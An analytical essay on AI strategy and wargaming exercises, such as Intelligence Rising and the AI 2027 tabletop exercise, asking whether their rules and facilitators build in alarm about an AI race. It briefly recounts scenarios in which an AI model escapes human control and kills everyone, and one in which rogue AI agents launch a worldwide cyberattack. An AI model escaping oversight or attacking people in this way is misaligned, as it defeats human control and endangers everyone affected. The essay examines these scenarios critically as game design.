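# Procedural Rhetoric and Advocacy in AI Strategy Games Built by AI Safety Organizations

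## Games about the future of AI and the people who build them

AI strategy games are role-playing sessions in which people act as governments, technology companies and sometimes the AI systems themselves, while AI grows more powerful each turn. Researchers worried about where AI is heading began building these games in 2017 and have since run them for AI company staff, students, congressional staffers and journalists. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one session in Paris, where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers raced one another to build human-level AI and put resources into capability ahead of safety research. One team released a model without being sure it was safe, and in the game's story the model escaped human control and killed everyone.

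The complaint against these games is that people who fear a race to advanced AI write a game that ends in a race and a disaster, and somebody then reports the result as an insight. (Racing here means developing AI faster than is safe, for fear that a rival gets there first.) The Paris players were playing Intelligence Rising, whose designers expect very powerful AI within a few years and think it highly likely to be dangerous. TIME wrote that this view is "baked into the game's rules" and that if the designers are wrong, their extrapolations have little to do with reality. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, by contrast, reported that six years of the game's simulations "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. If TIME is right about the rules, Axios was passing on the designers' opinion as a finding. That is hard to settle from the rulebook alone, because much of what happens in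 a session depends on the person running it.

### How a session works

Most of these games are tabletop exercises, facilitated sessions in which people play decision-makers in an unfolding scenario. The form comes from military wargaming. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) places it between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two responding to a prompt, usually with no consequences in the story. A full-scale wargame lasts days and can take a year to prepare.

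The facilitator runs the session and tells players what their actions lead to. Deciding those outcomes, which wargamers call adjudication, can be done by applying a fixed rule, rolling dice or using judgement.

In a hypothetical turn set in 2028, the team playing China secretly tells the facilitator that it will try to steal the weights of the leading American model. (The weights are the numbers that make a model work, so anyone who copies them has the model.) Under a fixed rule, the facilitator compares China's cyber power of 4 with the American company's security level of 3, and the theft succeeds because China's score is higher. Under a dice rule, the facilitator might roll two dice and count any total of 8 or more as a success, which gives China about a 42% chance. With no rule, the facilitator considers how well companies guard their models and announces an outcome, for example that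 the thieves got the weights but the company noticed within a month.

All of these methods depend on someone's opinion of how hard the theft would be. Written rules at least let players see that opinion and argue with it. A modest difference of opinion also matters more over the length of a game. If China tries once in each of four turns, theft succeeds at least once in 88% of games when the target on the dice is 8, but in only 29% when the target is 11. Two designers who disagreed about company security could each honestly report what usually happens in their games and give opposite answers.

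Real games mix the methods. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports that outcomes in early versions of Intelligence Rising depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", and that the game later used dice to decide whether research projects succeeded. Professional wargamers sometimes give adjudication to a "white cell", one or more people with no other part in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that this can prevent players' doubts about the facilitator, including unspoken ones.

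### The main games

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. In July 2017, two people from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, first tried out an AI role-play with Shahar Avin, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Their three-person session "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Avin developed the idea from 2018 with Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others, and the group produced a structured version in 2019. A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, and each round represents two years. The game now has five versions, including an online game, a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. The British charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has owned the game since 2024.

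The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI, and its best-known publication is AI 2027, a month-by-month story of a race between the United States and China. Its tabletop exercise takes four hours, suits 8 to 14 people, and has been run more than thirty times, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Lessons from more than a dozen sessions went into AI 2027, and the exercise then took its starting position from the story, in which an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has already stolen the weights. Play therefore begins after the theft, which was still a gamble in the invented turn above.

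For a 2026 session, the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance moves that opening to January 2028 and gives the leading company an AI that can work like a remote employee. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone the players do not and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The project has also tried quite different starting assumptions. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX*, a player's account, describes a session in which the American government was far more worried and more competent than the player expected the real one to be.

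The Endgame is a smaller project, by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix rather than by an organisation. About forty people played it in Berkeley, California, in early 2026, in three rounds that took roughly an hour and a half in total. They played AI companies, the American and Chinese governments, investors, the public or the AI. The game had no resource system, so a team could declare that it was releasing a new model or launching a cyberattack, and Phoenix, as game master, decided the result. He intended to present the game to AI executives at a conference and then not run it again. One participant has planned a larger successor in which money, talent and computing power would limit what a team can do.

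For a comparison from outside the safety movement, RAND, an American research organisation that describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, runs a series called Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost any task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and advise the president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-turn crisis exercise held once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with fifteen to twenty senior officials each time. In that scenario, criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

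These exercises differ from the others in two ways that matter for the complaint. All the players belong to one government, so they have no rival team to race against, and the disaster arrives in the opening briefing, so nobody could mistake it for a result. RAND reports what the players argued about. In Robot Insurgency they wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and the European officials debated whether they faced a national crisis at all. The comparison is imperfect because the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute, helped develop the European exercises, and the team drew on the *International AI Safety Report*. The other designers would like a similar audience, and Axios reports that Gruetzemacher hopes to put Intelligence Rising in front of the Trump administration.

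Two new games from 2026 seem to borrow from older ones. One is an online game for five teams, set in the world of AI 2027, which Contrary made for a research retreat. An AI system reads every team's decisions and narrates what happens next, without dice or a human facilitator. Like some earlier games, the game settles outcomes by judgement, but the AI system does the judging, and no designer has written down its assumptions about theft, war or regulation as rules.

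The other newcomer is a documentary, *Intelligence Rising*, which the director Elena Andreicheva brought to the CPH:DOX festival in Copenhagen in March. It shows well-known people playing a wargame about AI, including the retired American general Stanley McChrystal and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, according to SXSW London's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) listing. The British Council (2026) credits the wargame to Marc Warner, co-founder of the AI company Faculty, so the shared title doesn't show that the film records the charity's game. The publicity is inconsistent about whether the film is a warning. The British Council's synopsis promises "a stark warning", while the appeal on Creative Visions' *Intelligence Rising* page, which seeks money to run wargames for governments, says the film is "not a warning about AI" and calls it a rehearsal. In a review also titled *Intelligence Rising*,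 Rubashevska (2026) objected that the ominous music and futuristic set push the story toward doom and leave viewers little room to weigh the arguments.

### Who plays and who pays

The best figures are for Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Seven were for university courses and seven for think tanks or other non-governmental organisations, with slightly fewer for student groups and for training courses. Four were for AI companies and two for insurers. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often conclude that AI risk deserves priority. Groups mostly heard of the game by word of mouth. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

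That makes for informed play, but it also means that many players had probably met the argument about AI races before playing and might have expected a race regardless of what the rules encouraged. The AI Futures Project draws on a similar pool. Its past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, though it has also hosted congressional staffers and journalists. The officials in RAND's European exercises look like the clearest exception.

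Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising. The rest were free, and the facilitators often waived their fees even when a client paid. The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker within effective altruism, funded the project early on, and an individual donor, Ramana Kumar, funded it later. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* page shows that the charity that now owns the game had income of about £232,000 in the year to April 2024 and £307,000 the year after, with no government contracts or grants. The AI Futures Project also takes donations. It now has a policy to promote too, Kokotajlo's "AI 2040: Plan A", which Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* page describes as a pathway to delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

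The designers, many of the players and some of the funders shared a worry about AI before any game began, so critics have some reason to look closely at the rules. But that shared worry doesn't reliably show what the rules contain, because careful designers can write rules that allow for their own views being wrong.

### Why people fear a race, and who disagrees

The fear of a race comes from an argument about incentives. Suppose two companies each believe that whoever builds the most advanced AI first will gain enormous wealth and power. Each would prefer that both spend months on careful testing, but neither can check that the other is doing so, and a company that waits alone expects to lose. So both hurry, and the technology arrives with less testing than either wanted. The problem is worse between governments, because no court can make a rival state keep a promise. In a 1993 essay that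 TIME quotes, the writer Vernor Vinge argued similarly that the advantage of each advance is so compelling that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. More recently, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, spoke of an "arms race" logic in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). Harris thinks the logic can break once people fear an outcome in which everyone loses more than they fear losing to a rival.

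Many people reject this picture, for different reasons. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, agreed in 2025 that a race was under way but thought the danger lay in losing it, and warned that needless regulation would let China win. Vice President Vance said in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI plan, told TIME that most colleagues thought a runaway process of AI improving itself was unlikely. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but sees no conflict between safety and trying to win, because an AI that works against its makers is of little value to them. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, accuses the technology world of inventing doomsdays while neglecting a real one that flared up between nuclear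 powers.

Any of these people could write a game too. In one by Sacks, slowing down would presumably be how the United States loses.

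## Procedural rhetoric: how rules make a claim

In a game by Sacks, a rule could replace a speech about China. Every turn an American company spent on safety testing would move the Chinese team one step closer to winning. Players who tested carefully would lose and could work out the lesson for themselves.

Ian Bogost, a game designer and scholar, named this way of arguing in *Persuasive Games* (2007). Procedural rhetoric is persuasion through rules and processes that the audience acts out, rather than through words or images. Bogost (2008), in *The Rhetoric of Video Games*, defines it more briefly as "the practice of using processes persuasively". Most of his examples are video games, but the book's definition, quoted in First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality*, covers "processes in general and computational processes in particular", so it includes tabletop exercises and even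 hide-and-seek. When an older child has to count for longer so that younger ones can find better hiding places, Bogost writes, the rule suggests a value of equity, even though nobody has mentioned fairness.

### How a player completes the argument

A designer starts from a real process, such as borrowing money, and writes rules that behave like it in a few respects. The rules allow the player a range of actions, which Bogost calls a possibility space. The player tries some of these actions, gradually learns how the system works, and then decides whether the real process works the same way.

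Bogost models procedural rhetoric on the enthymeme, Aristotle's term for an argument with an unstated premise, according to Ferrari's thesis *The judgment of procedural rhetoric*, which Bogost supervised. "Socrates is human, so he will die" is an enthymeme because the listener must supply the premise that all humans die. In a game, the main premise the player must supply is that the world resembles the rules. No rule can contain that premise, and a player who does not accept it learns only about the game.

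Bogost's best-known example is Animal Crossing, a Nintendo game about life in a village of cartoon animals. The player arrives penniless and takes on a mortgage from Tom Nook, a raccoon who owns the village shop and sells houses. The player earns money by catching fish and insects. Once the player has paid off the house, Nook offers a larger one with a larger mortgage and repeats the offer at every visit until the player accepts. The last renovation costs more than 700,000 bells, the village currency, and an ordinary catch sells for between 300 and 1,000, so paying it off that way takes at least 700 catches.

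Bogost watched his five-year-old son run into the problem. The boy wanted furniture, then a bigger house to put it in, and the bigger house had room for more furniture. Nook's shop grew from a wooden shack into a two-storey department store as the player's payments came in, while the other animals kept their small houses and never went shopping.

In the village, the player needs more space for possessions, borrows to get it, and so enriches the lender, who uses the money to sell more possessions. To read this as a criticism of consumer life, the player has to assume that real mortgages and shopping work in much the same way. Bogost accepts that a player might instead come away more eager to own things. He also offers no evidence that Nintendo intended the criticism. He allows for this by saying that some designers make claims through rules inadvertently, but that admission makes his definition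 a little awkward, because persuasion is normally deliberate.

The Republicans in the Illinois House of Representatives commissioned Take Back Illinois for the 2004 state election, and Bogost designed it. One of its four linked parts is about medical malpractice. In that part, the player has to raise public health to a target before the year ends. Sick citizens infect their neighbours, and the gravely ill die unless the player sends them to a medical office. The player can also change how much the state invests in medical research and the maximum that courts may award for noneconomic damages, such as pain and suffering. While that maximum stays high, so do doctors' insurance premiums. Doctors then tend to leave the state, and the player has nowhere to send patients. Bogost says the player cannot win without lowering the maximum.

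That makes it a stipulated result, an outcome the rules guarantee whatever the players do. If every winner in Illinois cut malpractice damages, we would learn nothing about malpractice from their choices. Any information about the real state is in the links Bogost built in, from damages to premiums and from premiums to departing doctors. A trial lawyer might think insurers set premiums high for other reasons, but the game has no setting for regulating insurers, so she couldn't act on her view.

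Bogost says the player isn't "brainwashed" but comes to understand the candidates' position and can then accept or reject it. That seems fair for a game that a campaign openly released as its own. It would be much less fair if somebody counted the winning strategies and reported them as research on health policy.

### Where a designer's views can enter

Animal Crossing lets the player turn down the bigger house, whereas Take Back Illinois can't be won without the campaign's policy. Gonzalo Frasca, a Uruguayan game designer and researcher, had already drawn this sort of distinction in *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003), which describes four levels at which a simulation can carry ideology. The table's AI examples for depiction and available actions come from real exercises, and the other two are invented.

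| Level | Frasca's example | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| What the game depicts | New character images could turn the shooting game Quake into a fight between Israelis and Palestinians | The AI 2027 exercise opens after China has stolen the leading model |
| What players can do | The Sims allows same-sex couples without requiring them | All the players in RAND's exercises belong to one government, so they cannot race a rival team |
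| What counts as winning | The player of Super Mario has to rescue the princess | The first company to build AGI wins, whatever happens to everyone else |
| Whether players can change the rules | Some games come with tools for making modified versions | Players may reset the odds of stealing a model before they start |

The rules a designer leaves out can matter as much as the rules they include. Frasca's example is SimCity, a city-building game with no set way to win. Its designers could still convey a view by including or omitting rules about public transport, race or ecology.

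Designers can also express an opinion through a game's difficulty. Frasca imagines a game called Strike-man, in which the player organises a strike. A novelist or film director telling a story about a strike has to choose whether the workers win. They lose in Émile Zola's novel *Germinal* and win in Ken Loach's film *Bread and Roses*. A game designer can make winning possible and decide how hard it is. Frasca notes that the designer's opinion is well hidden, because players experience it as a hard game and never see it as a statement.

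In an AI game, the same thing could happen with treaties. Suppose one designer's rules let a treaty between the United States and China hold if the facilitator rolls 7 or more on two dice, which happens 58% of the time. Another designer requires 11 or more, so the treaty holds 8% of the time. Both could truthfully say their players were free to cooperate. The second game would still produce a steered result, an outcome that players could avoid but that the goals, payoffs or adjudication make likely. A critic who looked only for rules that forced a disaster would miss it.

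### Pictures, simplifications and mistakes

Some political games get their politics entirely from the artwork. In Mayor Munch, a version of Pac-Man about an election in Toronto, a candidate runs around a maze eating ballots and avoiding rivals. Treanor, Schweizer and colleagues say in *Proceduralist Readings* that its makers chose Pac-Man because voters knew it, not because it suited an election. To test whether a game's argument depends on its artwork, one can change the names and pictures and see whether the argument remains. Rubashevska's complaint about ominous music in the *Intelligence Rising* documentary is also about presentation, and would apply whatever rules the wargame had.

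The test has limits, because rules without a theme mean very little. Treanor and colleagues give the example of an object that vanishes when it touches another. The same rule represents eating if the objects are a hamburger and an open mouth, and an attack if they are a cannonball and a chicken. Rod Humble designed The Marriage, a game of moving squares, to try to express his ideas about marriage through rules alone, but even this game depends on one square being pink and the other blue.

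Simplification is a different matter, since every model leaves something out. Animal Crossing, for example, has no compound interest, but adding it would worsen the player's debt without changing Bogost's reading, so the omission looks harmless. An omission becomes part of the argument when restoring what was left out would change the conclusion. Treating China as a single team may be harmless in a game about whether spies can steal a model, but it assumes the answer in a game about whether Beijing could make its AI companies slow down.

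A designer can also make a mistake. Suppose a designer wants theft to succeed about once in twelve attempts, which means requiring 11 or more on two dice, but prints 8 on the card. Players will often see models stolen and may conclude that theft is easy, even though the designer doesn't believe this. Players can't tell whether the number is a mistake or a claim unless they ask about it. A designer who made a mistake will correct it, while one who defends 8 as realistic is making a claim.

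What a designer says the rules are for also matters. Mark Nelson, in *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, treats a scientific model as one kind of procedural argument, a set of procedures plus the statement that they accurately describe something. Satire is another kind. During the 1964 American presidential campaign, Robert Abelson's "Goldwater machine" simulated the candidate Barry Goldwater's opinions on current events, and its output blamed communists for everything. The program was meant to mock Goldwater, not to provide evidence about communists. The rules of an AI game could similarly be a forecast, a warning or a deliberate exaggeration, and players have to guess which if the designers don't tell them.

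### The Landlord's Game and September 12th

Procedural rhetoric is much older than Bogost's name for it. Lizzie Magie was a follower of Henry George, who wanted a single tax on land. In 1902 she described her board game, The Landlord's Game, to The Single Tax Review as "a practical demonstration of the present system of land-grabbing". The introduction to her rules, quoted in American Heritage, says that the game should show why landlords have an advantage over other businesspeople and how the single tax would discourage speculation.

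Magie wrote two sets of rules, one in which players tried to get rich by monopoly and one in which everybody benefited when anyone created wealth. The comparison made her case, because players could see that changing the rules produced a different society on the same board. In today's terms, the second set was close to a variant, a version of a game that changes one stated assumption. Early players seem to have preferred the monopolist rules, according to an article quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Monopoly and the Single Tax* (2013).

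Monopoly, which descends from Magie's game, kept the bankruptcies and dropped the alternative. Players still see one person end up with everything, but few seem to conclude that land should be taxed. In *Encoding Through Procedure*, Robinson (2018) still defends the game as criticism because it offers players a fantasy of wealth and leaves them angry and despairing. Robinson objects to a proposal by some game designers to make Monopoly more fun by helping whoever is losing, a change the designers admitted might make it less like real monopoly.

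Bogost's definition holds only partly for Monopoly. The rules contain a claim about how wealth accumulates, but the judgement that this is a bad way to run a country came from Magie's other rules and her writing about them. Without those, the same process works equally well as a family pastime.

September 12th is a harder case because nobody can win it. Frasca's NewsGaming.com released it in September 2003 as a comment on the American war on terror. The player aims missiles at terrorists who walk among civilians in a town. Frasca described the basic idea as "violence generates more violence" in the launch announcement, which survives on The NEXT's *September 12th, A Toy World*. Every attack on terrorists also kills civilians, other civilians mourn the dead and become terrorists, and after a couple of minutes terrorists fill the screen.

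The game has no goal, so its message depends on what the player can do, which is fire or hold fire. Treanor and colleagues call leaving out an ending "a pointed rhetorical strategy", and it works well here because a player looking for a way to win eventually notices that shooting never helps. But a player who believes that careful strikes can spare bystanders has no way to carry one out. If Frasca had run the game a thousand times and published the average number of terrorists, he would have been measuring his own rule. He didn't, and his announcement told people what he thought before they played.

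### Whether players make the meaning

Miguel Sicart, who taught game design at the IT University of Copenhagen, argues in *Against Procedurality* (2011) that this approach reduces players to activating a finished message. He thinks the meaning comes from what players do, and real players ignore goals, renegotiate rules and often care more about one another than about the game. Drawing on the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, he says play resembles work when it serves a designer's purpose.

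Sicart's neatest piece of evidence is that Humble and another designer, Jason Rohrer, published statements explaining games whose rules were supposed to carry the meaning. "If rules contain the meaning, what is the need for an author statement?" he asks. He also points out that proceduralists mostly discuss single-player puzzle games, where behaviour is easier to predict than it is in a group. In AI strategy games, by contrast, a dozen or more people pursue their own plans and talk to one another throughout.

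Sicart complains that proceduralists have no data on what players take from their games. He has little data himself, though he cites studies in which T. L. Taylor found that online players constantly negotiate the rules.

Nelson noticed that two of Sicart's complaints are in tension. Sicart says that rules hold less meaning than proceduralists believe, but he also worries about preachy games that leave players no part in making the meaning. If such games exist, rules can carry a message. Nelson suggests that Sicart really objects to heavy-handed games, much as someone might object to propaganda films without denying that films can persuade. Nelson's logic holds, but it doesn't answer Sicart's point about groups.

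Others deny that they ever left the player out. In *On the Maintenance of Meaning*, Zhou, Gonzalez and colleagues quote a 2013 reply by Mike Treanor and Michael Mateas, who said that a process inside a computer is only a flow of electrons unless somebody interprets it. First Person Scholar's defence also rejects the charge that procedural rhetoric ignores the player. Ferrari takes a middle position, keeping the enthymeme but arguing that players' choices can change the message a design team intended. The dispute peaked at a 2013 conference panel. Robinson reports that Bogost and Sicart seemed to agree there that their ideas were compatible.

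Sicart ends his article by asking only that an analysis of play accompany every analysis of rules. This is good advice for AI games, because a rulebook shows what players could do and what they gained by doing it, but only a record of the session shows why they did it. Players who arrived expecting a race might race under almost any rules. It would be much better evidence that the rules were responsible if players kept proposing treaties and the treaties kept failing.

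Nelson quotes Sarah Roberts's warning that interactive art can create an illusion of democracy, in which the artist seems to share the power of choice but has planned for every option. Asking players whether they felt free therefore won't establish whether they were.

### Tracing a claim to particular rules

Treanor and colleagues developed a method for checking what a game's rules support. The analyst first lists the objects, scores, goals and controls without interpreting them, so a dishonest politician spreading lies becomes an object that makes a meter go down. The analyst then describes the rules, followed by the behaviour they encourage. After that, the analyst adds the theme and the feel of playing, states any cultural assumptions, and derives a meaning from the combination. At each step, the analyst must name the earlier pieces that the step depends on.

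Treanor and colleagues tried this on Bailout: The Golden Parachute, a phone game about the rescue of American companies after 2008. The player drops chief executives from a plane onto the cars of ordinary people. The executives flail as they fall and die in elaborate ways, so the game appears to be about punishing them. But the player earns at least 100 points when an executive lands on a car and loses a life when one hits the ground. Punishing executives therefore ends the game, and the rules do little to support the satire its makers advertised. Treanor and colleagues suggest that just renaming the score "Corporate Greed" would have sharpened the satire.

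The method also works on an invented game about AI. Two companies each get four points a turn to divide between capability and safety, and the first to reach 12 capability points wins. A company that puts one point a turn into safety needs four turns to finish and loses to a company that puts everything into capability, which needs only three. After a game or two, nobody puts points into safety. Players may conclude that competition makes AI companies careless.

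That conclusion depends heavily on the rule that safety contributes nothing to winning. Jake Sullivan, who sees no conflict between safety and winning, would presumably reject it. If a company also needed four safety points to win, both companies would take four turns and neither would gain by skipping safety. They would still compete, but the game would no longer carry its lesson about carelessness.

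Zhou and colleagues doubt that the method is as strict as it looks. Their example is a reading of BurgerTime, a 1982 arcade game in which food chases a chef who is assembling burgers. Treanor and Mateas concluded that the game was about the craft of cooking. Touching the food kills the chef, which fits that reading poorly, and they explained that the game wouldn't work otherwise. Zhou and colleagues object that this justifies a rule by a meaning already chosen, when the meaning was supposed to come from the rules. The criticism is fair, but Treanor and colleagues never said they could prove what a game means. Their method still helps two people who disagree about a game find the step where their readings differ.

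### Meanings that nobody intended

Robinson wanted to show that a designer could make a precise argument with rules, but the resulting games repeatedly conveyed other meanings as well. One, Gets It Better, is a board game about bullying at school. Players collect happiness tokens and can steal them by bullying. A bullied player can leave the game for good, which represents suicide, and the bullies then lose tokens to guilt. Robinson wanted to show people holding back from cruelty because they feared the consequences, and players often did hold back.

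But Robinson had also limited the supply of each kind of token, partly to create conflict and partly because it made the game easier to build. Players found themselves in a school where friendship could run out, and they couldn't tell whether this was part of the argument or only there to make the game work. Many also said they could learn little about suicide from a game that left out depression. Some refused to bully anyone, which undermined a design that relied on players trying to win.

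AI games could easily have the same problem. A designer might represent computing power with a fixed pile of tokens because tokens are cheap and easy to count. Players would learn that one country's gain in computing power is always another's loss, a lesson the designer may never have considered.

Even an ordinary convention like having a single winner can make a claim. In Diplomacy, a board game about Europe in the early twentieth century, players start with roughly equal forces and need allies to gain ground. Only one can win, so every alliance has to end, and the player who ends it gains an advantage. Robinson reads this as a statement about trust between the European powers. A game about AI treaties with a single winner would probably produce betrayals too, even if the designer chose that rule only because games usually have one.

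Robinson also doubts that a game can explain a system to someone who doesn't already know it. He compares this to describing the number 10 only as having two digits, which is true of ninety numbers. If he is right, experienced AI researchers may recognise the argument in an AI game because they already knew it, while newcomers may find a different one.

### When a person decides what happens

Most of this theory concerns software, where the designer finishes the rules before anyone plays. Frasca also discusses forum theatre, a simulation run by people, which the Brazilian director Augusto Boal developed. Actors repeat a short play about an oppressive situation while audience members take turns as the protagonist and try out solutions. If a spectator stands up to a boss, for example, the response shows what the actor playing the boss thinks a boss would do.

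The facilitator of an AI game is in much the same position as that actor. Frasca compares the designer of a simulation to a legislator, who writes laws without knowing exactly what will happen under them. The facilitator is then the judge, who has to make new law whenever a player tries something the rules don't cover. In the invented theft, the facilitator ruled that the thieves got the weights but the company noticed within a month. That ruling reflects one opinion about how well companies guard their models and another about how quickly they detect a theft. The facilitator may have formed both on the spot, in which case part of the game's argument was made during play.

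A critic can't trace that part of the argument from the rulebook alone, and would need a record of the rulings and the reasons for them. Two sessions with identical rules could also support opposite conclusions about company security. But a player who thinks the theft would have failed can say so and perhaps change the facilitator's mind. Players of Take Back Illinois could not challenge the game's treatment of insurance premiums in this way.

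Players also have to supply a different premise when a facilitator, rather than software, runs the game. Instead of accepting that the world resembles the rules, they have to accept that the facilitator knows how the world works, and they may do so quite readily if the facilitator studies AI for a living.

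## Exploratory games, persuasive games and advocacy intent

An AI researcher who facilitates a game might run a session to learn from the players, to teach them, or to change their minds. The briefing and the dice could be the same in all three cases, so players may be unable to tell which purpose the session serves.

Designers run exploratory games to find out something they do not already know, and make persuasive games to bring players to a view the designers already hold. Teaching games fall awkwardly between the two, because a teacher also knows in advance what the class should learn. Ellie Bartels, who co-directs the Center for Gaming at RAND, gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The game takes ten or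 fifteen minutes, and the teacher designs the entire world in which students make their decisions. Bartels thinks such games reinforce basic ideas but leave students little room to add their own understanding.

When a teacher has two students play a prisoner's dilemma in a short lesson, nobody calls it propaganda, because nobody disputes the arithmetic. The same lesson becomes persuasive if the teacher fears an AI race and tells the students that they are OpenAI and Google, because people disagree about whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Jake Sullivan, for example, would presumably say that the payoffs are wrong because skipping safety doesn't benefit the companies.

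An article in Lawfare lists the main uses of wargames as teaching, exploration and analysis, and leaves out persuasion. A set of course slides, *Wargaming for Security Analysis*, includes something similar in a table of common mistakes, a game built "to prove a preferred plan works". The slides recommend starting with a question instead and adding a reviewer who attacks the plan.

### Bartels's four kinds of policy game

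In 2020 Bartels reviewed the games used to inform policy and sorted them into four kinds, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. The table adds an AI example of each. The first example is something Avin and colleagues wanted to explore with Intelligence Rising, the second is close to something RAND plans, and the last two are invented.

| Kind of game | What the people running it want | An AI example |
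|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Experts' mental models of a problem and how it may develop | How do governments and AI companies get on as the companies grow richer? |
| Alternative conditions | How decisions change when circumstances change | Do officials respond differently to a cyberattack if they can quickly trace it? |
| Innovation | Options that break with current policy | Can players devise an AI treaty that nobody has proposed? |
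| Evaluation | A judgement of players' actions against a standard | Do officials follow the emergency plan for a rogue AI? |

All four require somebody to collect data, and some require a lot of it. An alternative conditions game needs at least two versions so that the designer can compare them. Innovation can take decades. Games at the US Naval War College between the world wars influenced the tactics that later dominated the Pacific, and Bartels attributes this kind of success to running a game many times with different scenarios, roles and rules. A student in any one session might have seen an ordinary role-play, since only the staff could compare sessions and see what the college was learning.

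None of the four kinds exists mainly to teach, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as "primarily designed for pedagogical purposes". They also draw policy recommendations from what happened in it. Those aims are compatible up to a point, because designers can learn a good deal from watching people play. But if players learn exactly what the designers set out to teach, the designers have learned very little about the game's subject.

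### Three tests

Designers can call almost any game an exploration, so their label doesn't settle whether it is exploratory or persuasive. It helps to ask whether the game could have ended differently, whether any ending would have changed the designers' minds, and how people use the results afterwards.

Take Back Illinois fails on the ending because nobody can win it without the campaign's policy. An early, unstructured version of Intelligence Rising does much better, since it's hard to see what an advocate would gain by arranging the way one session in Cambridge ended. Three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other services kept most people content. China was preparing to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Somebody had built AGI, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged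 from 25% to 75%.

This test is fairly easy to pass, though. A game with the invented treaty that holds 8% of the time would pass, because players are free to cooperate and a designer can point to the rare session in which the treaty worked. The frequency of each ending and the rule that produces it also matter.

To apply the second test, designers need to say before a session which endings would surprise them and what they would then reconsider. Suppose a designer expects AI treaties to collapse, but the players sign one that lasts the whole game. A designer who is exploring will want to know how the players did it, and may decide that the rules made treaties too fragile. A designer who is persuading will probably decide that the players were unrealistic and make treaties harder next time.

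Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, is the usual cautionary example. Bartels (2016), in *Getting the Most Out of Your Wargame*, calls it a "famously failed wargame". The officer commanding the enemy side sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack, and the organisers then refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. Restarting was reasonable because they had live troops to train, but the eventual American success did not show whether the fleet could survive that attack.

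Designers only partly control how their results are used. A journalist can turn an honest exploration into propaganda, though an advocate can also say "play this and you'll see what worries us" without misleading anyone. In the same War on the Rocks article, Bartels tells people who commission wargames that broad questions tend to generate areas for future analysis, while focused ones generate more specific hypotheses. By that standard, Axios claimed too much when it reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm". Policy recommendations also need more support than a hypothesis, although some of those that Gruetzemacher and colleagues make may well have it from other sources.

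### Intent and effect

Advocacy intent is a designer's aim for players to finish the game holding a particular view or wanting a particular policy. Persuasive effect is a change in what players believe, and a game can have either without the other.

Robinson did not intend the bullying game to teach players that friendship can run out. Bartels describes a similar danger in classroom role-play. Students bring in their own information, the instructor can't listen to every conversation, and play may firmly reinforce things that "are not actually correct". In an AI game, a player who is confident but wrong about Chinese law could mislead everyone else at the table without any involvement from the designer.

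A designer can also try to alarm people and fail. Dougherty, in *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, recalls several prominent pandemic wargames from the years before COVID-19. They often anticipated the course of the pandemic and the policy problems governments would face, but ended up as "an ironic historical footnote". Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enabling change* (2022), which favours using strategy games to transform policy-making, breaks that process into steps: the session has to take place, it has to change how participants think, and they then have to act. The pandemic games took place, but governments' later failures don't show which of the other steps went wrong, because the players may have left convinced and lacked the money or authority to act.

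Evidence of a designer's intent has to come from what the designer writes, puts in the rules and does with the results, because surveys of players can't reveal it.

### What the designers say they want

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that Intelligence Rising has two purposes, to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The emphasis has shifted since 2020, when Avin and colleagues named the two primary purposes as exploring futures and training AI developers and policy professionals. They mentioned raising awareness only in a longer list of benefits, which also included promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI".

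The phrase "raising awareness" implies that there is a serious risk, even though it sounds neutral. Dean Ball's former colleagues, most of whom thought runaway self-improvement unlikely, would probably call the same activity spreading a theory. The phrase therefore shows advocacy intent, but fairly mild intent, because it describes promoting a belief about risk without saying what anyone should do about it.

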